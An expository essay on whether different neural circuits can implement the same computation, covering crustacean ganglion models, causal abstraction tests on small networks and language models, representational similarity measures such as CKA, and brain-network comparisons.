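The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons, moves the muscles of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, about once a second. To find out how precisely this circuit has to be tuned, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built a computer model with one cell for each group (*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, 2004). They gave every cell several possible sets of membrane properties and every connection several possible strengths, then simulated all the combinations, which came to more than 20 million circuits.

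About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then set stricter limits, based on lobster recordings, on features such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. About 450,000 circuits, or 2%, met all of them. Some of these had almost identical rhythms although their connections and membrane properties were very different. Marder's group also found variation in real animals. Ion currents measured in the same identified neuron differed two- to fourfold between crabs.

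This is degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same function. Requiring the rhythm still rules out most settings, since 98% of the simulated circuits failed to produce it. The successful circuits also share one wiring diagram and differ in the strengths of their connections and the membrane properties of their cells, so whether they count as different mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. These differences can matter when conditions change. Crab ganglia keep their rhythm at temperatures the animals normally encounter, but when researchers heated them further, the rhythm broke down differently in different animals.

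Conversely, one wiring diagram can support several behaviours. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. One of these neurons, AWC, detects certain odours that the worm normally approaches. Makoto Tsunozaki, Sreekanth Chalasani and Cornelia Bargmann reported in 2008 that worms with a defect in one enzyme avoided these odours instead, although AWC still responded to them normally. The evidence suggested that AWC was signalling to other neurons differently. Normal worms can also learn to avoid an odour they used to approach. So the map shows which neurons AWC can influence, but not whether the worm will approach or retreat.

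The same part of a language model can also serve several behaviours. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in GPT-2 Medium in which the name task's circuit shared about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Finding the name circuit's heads in another model therefore doesn't establish that the model uses them for names.

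### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model's behaviour, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues did so for networks small enough to search almost exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained the networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their main example is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their XOR network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output.

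Researchers can look for a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for the name task. Or they can propose an algorithm first and then search the network for places that hold its intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies.

For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off above which the neuron's activity counts as 1. An interpretation was valid if the gates' values matched the neurons' activity throughout the circuit. The perfect circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

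A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Its activity was lowest when both inputs were 1, higher when both were 0, and highest when exactly one was 1. With a cut-off of 0.777, the neuron signals that the inputs are not both 1, and the output neuron has to combine this with another neuron's signal to get the answer. With a cut-off of 0.987, it signals that exactly one input is 1, which is already the answer, and the output neuron only has to copy it. The two interpretations describe the same activity but place the solution in different parts of the network. The total of 45,543 is therefore a count of descriptions, and many of them may apply to the same physical process.

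An intervention could help decide between these two. Suppose exactly one input is 1, and we replace this neuron's activity with its activity when both inputs are 0. The output should change from 1 to 0 if the output neuron copies this neuron, and stay at 1 if the output neuron relies on the other neuron alone.

Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention*. It is activation patching in which an algorithm predicts the result, and they use it to test for *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activity onto the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects.

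Take an algorithm for XOR with two variables. P is 1 if at least one input is 1, Q is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. For the input (1, 1), both variables are 1, so the output is 0. For (0, 1), P is 1 and Q is 0. If we run the algorithm on (1, 1) but use the value of Q from (0, 1), the output becomes 1. Now suppose that a certain neuron holds Q. We record its activity on (0, 1), insert it into the run on (1, 1), and check whether the network's output also becomes 1. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the two agree:

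IIA = (input pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all input pairs)

There are four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs. If the network and the algorithm agree on 12 of them, the IIA for Q is 75%.

For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues looked for mappings with a perfect IIA. They tested only two algorithms on their main example and found 159 such mappings, with some for each algorithm. On the other XOR network, they tested all 56 formulas of limited length that compute XOR. Four had perfect mappings, so the test ruled out most of the candidates but didn't single out one. Two of the four are similar. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, while the other checks that the inputs are neither both 1 nor both 0.

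When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity either, and Méloux and colleagues doubted that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

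By contrast, training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. This fits the contravariance principle, because fewer mechanisms can perform all the tasks when there are more of them. It also gives some reason to hope that large language models have fewer explanations per component than these networks do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

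Whether it matters that an explanation is not unique depends on its use. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets her do so. The problem is more serious for a researcher who studies one system, the source, to infer how another, the target, works. If four algorithms fit the source equally well, the target may share one that she never considered, and she may wrongly conclude that the two systems work differently.

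### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR networks, a variable such as Q corresponded to particular neurons. In larger networks, information about one variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activity into new coordinates. If *h* is the activity on the original input, *h′* is the activity on the donor input and φ is a reversible transformation, the swap is:

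h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(h′)))

The swap replaces only the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and φ⁻¹ turns the result back into ordinary activity. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize the IIA. Researchers usually restrict φ to rotations and reflections, which are linear. This is reasonable if networks encode variables as directions in activity space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the restriction.

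Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few further assumptions. The most important are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activity that produces it. If a layer's activity still identifies the whole input, a complicated enough φ can compute the algorithm's answer and select activity that makes the network output it. A perfect IIA then shows how powerful φ is and gives no evidence about what the network would have computed without it.

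They also trained such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network kept the results of those checks mainly in earlier layers. When φ was itself a neural network, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the results were kept. Complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80% even on networks with random weights.

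For the Mary-and-John task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models and an algorithm with a single variable, which records whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a complex φ, the IIA reached 100% even on untrained models. Pythia 410M begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results before, during and after this. A high IIA from such a map is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the order of names.

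In practice, the maps did not make every algorithm fit. An algorithm for the matching task that first copies one of the items stayed at chance, about 50%, even with a complex φ. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their φ was too small. Their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding it might require far more data or computing power than anyone would use.

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia 410M, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as one would expect if the map detects something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards this interpretation but could not justify it formally, and they noted that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

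*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports disagreement about whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences can store them in a clearly non-linear form, but according to the paper, no causal variable in a pretrained language model was known to have a non-linear representation as of August 2025. Whether a representation appears linear also depends on the choice of variable. Researchers first thought a network trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Others then found a linear representation by describing each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white.

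Another response is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. This test can detect whether the map has memorised its training examples, without assuming anything about whether representations are linear. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. A map that works equally well there can't be evidence of a learned mechanism. A researcher who claims that two models implement the same algorithm should apply both checks to each model, with the same limits on φ. Otherwise two unrelated models could both appear to implement it.

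### Different circuits for the same computation

Méloux and colleagues left open whether language models also have many equally good circuits. Makou and colleagues found that they do, at least for copying. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a sequence of five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The models had to predict the sixth word. Induction heads do this kind of copying, and the rule is the same whatever the words are. Makou and colleagues drew the words from four bands, from rarer to more common in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. For each model and condition, they ran the search method ACDC on three separate sets of examples, which gave 75 circuits in total.

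The circuits suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words contained more connections. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rarer ones. On average, only 27% of a circuit's connections in this model appeared in all five conditions.

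But repeated searches within one band also gave very different circuits. Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. In Pythia 1.4B, the overlap averaged 38.5% for circuits from the same band and 36.6% for circuits from different bands, so the band had a real but small effect.

To test whether the computation differed between bands, Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the improvement on every band. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions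 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70M parameters.

An interchange intervention gave the same result. The researchers replaced the activity at the final word with activity from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor sequence at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked almost exactly as well as swaps within one.

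For these results to mean much, the method must be able to detect different mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue showing which to use. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. When the method was applied to these six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule.

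The control shows that the method can detect a difference as large as that between copying and looking something up, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect subtle ones. In the main experiment, band-specific connections helped slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage vanished when the researchers set the removed activity to zero, so they attribute it to their usual ablation method. But setting activity to zero also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which would have made any advantage hard to see. The researchers also did not test for specialisation at particular word positions or among the features inside a component. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same broad transfer between bands, but did not reproduce the finding that rarer words have larger circuits.

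Earlier studies could miss such differences partly because of how they measured accuracy. Suppose a circuit includes one connection from head A to head B, but A also sends its output to 40 other components. The strict measure keeps only the selected connection. A looser measure, which is common in circuit research, keeps all of A's outgoing connections because A is part of the circuit. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy under the strict measure and about 97% under the looser one. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. A published circuit with a high score on the looser measure may therefore depend on many connections that its diagram leaves out.

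Two systems that behave the same way may use different mechanisms, but finding different circuits does not prove that they do. For example, the six models with GPT-2 small's design may use the same algorithm for the name task even though they differ in how many heads it takes to redirect the answer. Before concluding that two circuits are different mechanisms, a researcher should repeat the search for each and test whether each circuit works under the other's conditions.

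This exchange is possible only within one model. Nobody can run Pythia's circuit inside GPT-2 small, because the two models share no heads or connections. Comparing separate models requires a description that doesn't depend on their parts.

### Looking for what the solutions share

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) proposes studying the properties that stay the same across networks that solve the same task. The method looks for an *algorithmic core*, a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is necessary and sufficient for the task. It starts with a table *H* of the layer's activity on many inputs and a table *J* of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each activation. It then finds the leading directions of the product H Jᵀ. A direction ranks highly if activity varies along it and the output is sensitive to that variation.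 Schiffman tests whether the core is sufficient by removing everything else from the layer, and whether it is necessary by removing only the core.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds on sequences of four symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before it. Their weights had almost nothing in common. In each, a core of three dimensions out of 64 was necessary and sufficient. The cores lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, at angles of 75° to 90°. Yet the best-matching combinations of coordinates from any two cores had correlations close to 0.99. A simple rule for how activity in the core changes from one symbol to the next had nearly the same eigenvalues as the process that generated the sequences.

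It is less surprising than it sounds that the cores are orthogonal yet have a correlation of 0.99. Separately trained networks have no shared coordinates, and two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are usually close to orthogonal. The best prediction here also depends only on the current symbol, so a core needs little more than one point for each of the four symbols. Any four points that do not lie in one plane can be turned into any other four by stretching, rotating and shifting them. This would produce correlations near 1, and the eigenvalues would also match because the rule for moving between the points comes from the data. The experiment gives good evidence that all three networks encode the current symbol in a compact form that they use, but little evidence of how they turn it into a prediction.

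The language models are a harder test. Schiffman examined subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. He scored each prompt by how much the model preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was", then measured how often a plural prompt scored higher than a singular one, which would be 50% by chance. He found a single axis in a late layer of each model that accounted for most of the effect. With only this axis left in the layer, plural prompts scored higher at least 91% of the time. Removing the axis lowered this rate to 25% or less, and reversing activity along it lowered the rate to 10% or less. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%.

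The prompts' positions on the axis also correlated across models, at 0.92 to 0.97 among the three GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. When Schiffman pushed GPT-2 Medium along the axis while it generated text, it produced "all men is created equal". It also made errors with verbs that he had not used to find the axis.

Every model that gets agreement right has to distinguish singular from plural before it chooses a verb, so a related signal in a late layer is partly to be expected. The result is still informative because the models could have spread this signal over many directions instead of one axis. The scores after removal also suggest that the axis does not carry all the relevant information. If it did, removing it should leave the models at 50%. Scores below 25% mean that something else favours the wrong verb, perhaps the nearer noun.

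Schiffman also applied the method to the Mary-and-John task in the same six models. A core at the final word was enough to produce or reverse the answer, but removing it left the behaviour largely intact. He then extracted two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the final word. Removing both reduced performance to between 53% and 69%, and reversing either one made the models choose the wrong name. He also fitted a linear rule for how the state at the repeated name affects the state at the end. A rule taken from one model and translated into another's coordinates predicted an average of 60% of the change at the end, compared with 77% for the model's own rule.

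This is some of the best evidence so far that six models, from GPT-2 small to one with 32 billion parameters, share part of the name procedure. In all six, information that determines the answer is present at the repeated name and influences the final word. But the cores don't show which heads detect the repetition. They also don't show whether later heads suppress the repeated name, as in GPT-2 small, or promote the other name directly, because either procedure could produce the same two cores.

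Cores also depend on the researcher's choice of task and score, and Schiffman has no systematic way to find the right questions for a model with many abilities. He accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to describe a mechanism in a complex system. A core can also leave out differences that matter in practice. In his networks for modular addition, all three cores used rotations, but the rotations differed. Two language models with the same agreement axis might find the subject of a sentence in different ways, so they might make different mistakes when a long phrase separates the subject from the verb.

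## Measuring how alike two systems represent things

Schiffman had to extract a separate core for each task in each model. Many researchers want a quicker method that gives a single number for how similarly two systems represent a set of inputs. They also want it to work on systems whose parts nobody can pair up, such as a language model and a monkey's visual cortex. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that a recent review found well over 30 such measures in use. A high score is often the main evidence for premise 3, so it matters what the score measures.

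### Comparing the similarities between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. To compare a network with a monkey's visual cortex on pictures of a dog, a cat and a car, researchers would proceed like this:

1. Show both systems the same pictures and record each response as a list of numbers, such as 4,000 activations in the network and the firing rates of 150 neurons in the monkey.
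2. Within each system, calculate how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, for example as one minus their correlation. Suppose the network gives 0.2 for dog and cat, 0.8 for cat and car, and 0.9 for dog and car, and the monkey gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7.
3. Correlate the two sets of differences, often by rank. Here both systems put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1.
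4. Shuffle the picture labels in one system and recalculate, to see how often chance would give such a score. With three pictures it would do so one time in six, which is why real studies use many more.

Nobody has to decide which activation corresponds to which neuron, because each system is compared with itself first.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has become the standard measure in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let *X* be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let *Y* be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is:

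CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from *Y* and one from *X*, which is the sum over all inputs of the product of their responses. The numerator also equals the overlap between the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. Williams points out that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes the same centring step.

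Suppose two networks, *X* and *Y*, have two neurons each. *Y* is a copy of *X*, rotated so that each neuron in *Y* mixes both neurons in *X*.

| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| B | −10 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| D | 0 | −5 | 4 | −3 |

The four entries of YᵀX are 120, −40, 160 and 30, and their squares add up to 42,500. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ both equal √42,500, so the score is exactly 1. The distance between any two inputs is also the same in both networks; for A and C, it is about 11.2.

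CKA ignores rotation because separately trained networks have no common set of axes. It is sensitive to some other linear changes, such as stretching one direction more than another. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignored every linear change would give the same score to all representations with at least as many neurons as inputs (provided the inputs' responses are linearly independent). In their tests, CKA matched the layers of networks trained from different starting weights, which earlier measures had failed to do.

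Two networks with a score of 1 can still behave differently at the next step. Suppose each neuron's value passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *X*, inputs B and D both become (0, 0), so every later layer must treat them the same. In *Y*, B becomes (0, 0) but D becomes (4, 0). CKA compares how inputs are arranged at one stage and ignores the axes, which can affect what the next stage does. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that a high CKA between two layers of one network shows similar geometry but doesn't establish that the later layer merely copies the earlier one.

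### Predicting one system from the other

Regression is more common for comparing networks with brain recordings. Researchers choose a layer and look for weights that turn its activations x₁, x₂, … into the response of one recorded neuron:

predicted response = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

They fit the weights on some of the images and predict the responses to the rest. The score for each neuron can be the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or the share of variance explained:

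R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A layer may have thousands of activations and the experiment only a few hundred images, so the regression could fit the training images perfectly even if there were no real relationship between the activations and the neuron's responses. Researchers usually penalise large weights to guard against this. They also correct for noise, since a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next.

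Regression tests prediction in one direction at a time. If one network encodes shape and colour and another encodes only shape, the first can predict the second perfectly, but not the reverse. Williams therefore warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. A high regression score means the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the recordings, whereas a high RSA or CKA score means the two systems arrange their inputs similarly.

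Like a probe, both kinds of score can show that information is present, but not that the system uses it or how it got there.

### How a few inputs can decide the score

With one neuron in each network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Suppose that on four inputs the first network gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and the second gives 1, 1, −1, −1. The products sum to 0, so CKA is 0. Then add two inputs, with both networks giving 10 on one and −10 on the other. The sum of products is now 200 and each network's sum of squares is 204, so CKA rises to (200/204)², or about 0.96, even though the networks are still uncorrelated on the first four inputs.

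Two networks can also get a low score despite matching on the ordinary inputs. If both give 1, −1, 1, −1 on those inputs, but only the first responds to the unusual ones, the score is 4² / (204 × 4), or about 0.02.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how low the score can go. Take a set of representations and a copy in which some of the points have moved a distance *c* in one direction, while a fraction ρ have stayed put. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches:

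(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / average of ‖x‖² over all points) × √D

*D* is the effective number of dimensions that the points occupy. Because CKA subtracts the averages, moving one point away from the rest is equivalent to moving all the rest away from it, so the formula covers a single outlier with ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 points have not moved relative to each other.

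Such a shift need not affect what the network does. In an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved some of the images' representations in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly towards zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The original was 85.9% accurate. A version with the CKA between all its layers made as high as possible reached 85.5%, and one with it made as low as possible reached 85.4%. They could make the grid of CKA scores between layers look like a Christmas tree or a goblin while losing at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

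A high score can be equally uninformative. CKA was fairly high between the early layers of three networks, one trained on correct labels, one on random labels and one untrained, even though the filters they applied to images were very different.

Most of these changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may not run into them. But the problem with outliers also occurs naturally. They cite a finding that a few dominant images made blocks of late layers in large networks look similar.

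Brain experiments often measure thousands of features on few stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA then tends towards 1 even for random, unrelated data. With so many features, random responses to any two stimuli are nearly orthogonal, so every stimulus looks about equally different from every other in both systems, and the two tables of similarities match. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this, and anyone who reports CKA between a brain scan and a network should use it.

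### Choosing between measures

One way to choose a similarity measure is to test how well it tracks changes in function. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), compared representations that differed in, for example, layer or random seed, measured how much a probe's accuracy changed, and ranked similarity measures by how closely they tracked that change. On vision tasks, CKA did about as well as Procrustes, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. But removing low-variance directions from a representation hardly changed the CKA score, even when this removed information the probe needed. Two networks could therefore score as nearly identical even if only one of them has a mechanism that depends on a low-variance signal.

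Later work has not identified a best measure. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a set of tests in which no measure was consistently best. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) disturbed 2% of the points in a representation. As the disturbance grew, the scores from CKA and two measures based on nearest neighbours fell almost to zero. Scores stayed high for measures that use only the order of distances, such as whether A is closer to B than to C.

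This makes ordinal measures a good choice when outliers are just noise. They are worse when the 2% are the inputs of interest, such as the rare prompts on which a model misbehaves, because those inputs barely affect the score.

Researchers can also test function more directly by *stitching* two networks together. They feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's late layers through a small trained map, and check whether the hybrid still works. If it does, the late layers can use what they receive. But because the map is trained, it can do some of the computation itself, much as the flexible maps did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that stitching and CKA could give considerably different results on inputs constructed so that the first network represents them in the same way as ordinary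 test images.

Williams recommends reporting several similarity measures and learning what each assumes. For a claim about mechanism, these measures are probably most useful for suggesting where to intervene. If two models' layers match up to the middle and then diverge, a researcher looking for a difference in the name procedure has a reason to start where they diverge.

### Networks and the visual cortex

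The best-known use of regression began with a 2014 study by Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues. They showed monkeys pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded from two areas of the visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. They then tried to predict the recordings from many computer models. Models that were better at recognising the objects tended to predict IT better. The best one explained about half of the variance in IT that any model could have explained, although the researchers had used no neural data to build it. Its top layer best matched IT, and an intermediate layer best matched V4.

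This was good evidence that the demands of object recognition push networks and brains towards related representations, because nobody had designed the model to resemble IT and the match could easily have failed. It also made possible the Brain-Score project, led by Martin Schrimpf, Jonas Kubilius and others, which from 2018 ranked networks by how well they predict recordings from visual areas and how closely they reproduce primates' pattern of errors. If networks that classified objects better also kept predicting the brain better, engineers would produce better models of the brain by building better classifiers.

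In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues attacked this reasoning. They objected mainly that ordinary photographs do not separate the features that could explain a good prediction. Aeroplanes, for example, usually have sky behind them. A network that detects sky and a brain that detects wings would both respond differently to aeroplanes than to cars, so the network could predict the brain's responses without computing the same thing. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists have done for decades, and argued that networks do badly on these. In one well-known test, networks shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin tend to answer "elephant", while people answer "cat".

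Several of the published replies accepted much of the evidence but disputed the conclusion. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a theory of vision has to start from actual images and make measurable predictions, and that few rivals to neural networks do this. They also wanted psychologists' experiments added to the common benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of a network trained to label photographs is evidence against that particular network, and one with a different design or training task might succeed.

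Both replies reasonably defend using networks in vision science, but neither justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high regression score. Supporting that inference requires testing with images for which the proposed mechanisms lead to different predictions, such as pictures of wings without sky.

The correlation has also weakened. The first Brain-Score results showed it levelling off among the more accurate classifiers. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on their recordings, the most accurate recent networks predicted IT worse than earlier ones. In work published in 2025, Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 models under controlled conditions and reported that larger models and more data kept improving the match with behaviour, while the match with neural recordings levelled off. As of 2025, better recognition was no longer a reliable sign of a better model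 of visual cortex. The 2014 result still holds for the much weaker models it compared. Learning to recognise objects at all may require features that the brain also uses, while the last gains in accuracy may come from features that it doesn't.

### Whether networks converge on one representation

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and texts are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either would have to recover the reality that produced them.

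Huh and colleagues tested whether vision and language models represent things alike by comparing nearest neighbours. They gave a vision model captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave a language model the captions. For each item, they found the ten others that each model represented most similarly, then counted how many the two lists shared. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for roughly 1,000 items, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

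Other results support parts of the hypothesis. Rishi Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that they could translate between the representations of different text models without any examples of the same text in both, which would be impossible if the two had no common structure. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared how the language model DeepSeek-V3 represents English sentences and their Italian translations. Similarity was greatest in the middle layers according to CKA and two neighbour-based measures. In one version of the analysis, however, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where the other two measures were low. A researcher using only CKA would have concluded that the first layers also represent shared meaning, when they may not.

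Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores, so higher scores in larger networks don't necessarily show convergence. To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs and measured how high each score came out by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. They proposed the weaker hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

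How similar two models appear also depends on their training task and the test data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether image models that are similar on one set of pictures are also similar on another. This depended largely on the models' training task, and less on their architecture or size. Two models that are similar on photographs of animals may not be similar on medical scans.

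Even the strong form of the hypothesis would only describe representations. Two language models could have identical similarities between words, with "Mary" close to "Anna" and far from "store", and still use different attention heads to predict who gets the drink.

### A global workspace in a language model

A network can also be compared with a theory of the brain rather than with brain recordings. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, which many processors can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. It took no position on whether the models have experiences.

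They began with reportability, since people can usually put into words what they are aware of. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream *h* affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Combining J_ℓ with the model's last step, which turns the stream into logits, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of patterns that a few of these directions can form together.

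They then looked for three structural signatures of a workspace. The first was a restricted location. CKA between the directions at different layers showed an early, a middle and a late block, with the middle one running from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. A few dominant points can produce such blocks, so this would be weak evidence alone. Several other statistics changed at similar depths, but all relied on the same directions. In a more independent test, they blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activity shifted gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the depth onward it jumped to one country or the other.

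The second signature was limited capacity. About 25 directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point.

The third was broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads also seemed specialised to copy J-space content between tokens. When the researchers ablated the top 1% of these heads, the model reported a concept they had planted in it 9% of the time, down from 54%. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not reduce this rate.

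The interventions on content are the strongest part of the study. The model answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped its activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, it answered 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which holds about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest, which would mostly determine a CKA score. In a task where the model names something it has thought of, swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

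The theory also predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when prompted to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. This result could easily have been different, so it supports the comparison better than broadcasting does. It is less surprising that many parts of the network respond to the J-space directions, because the researchers had selected them for their average effect on the output.

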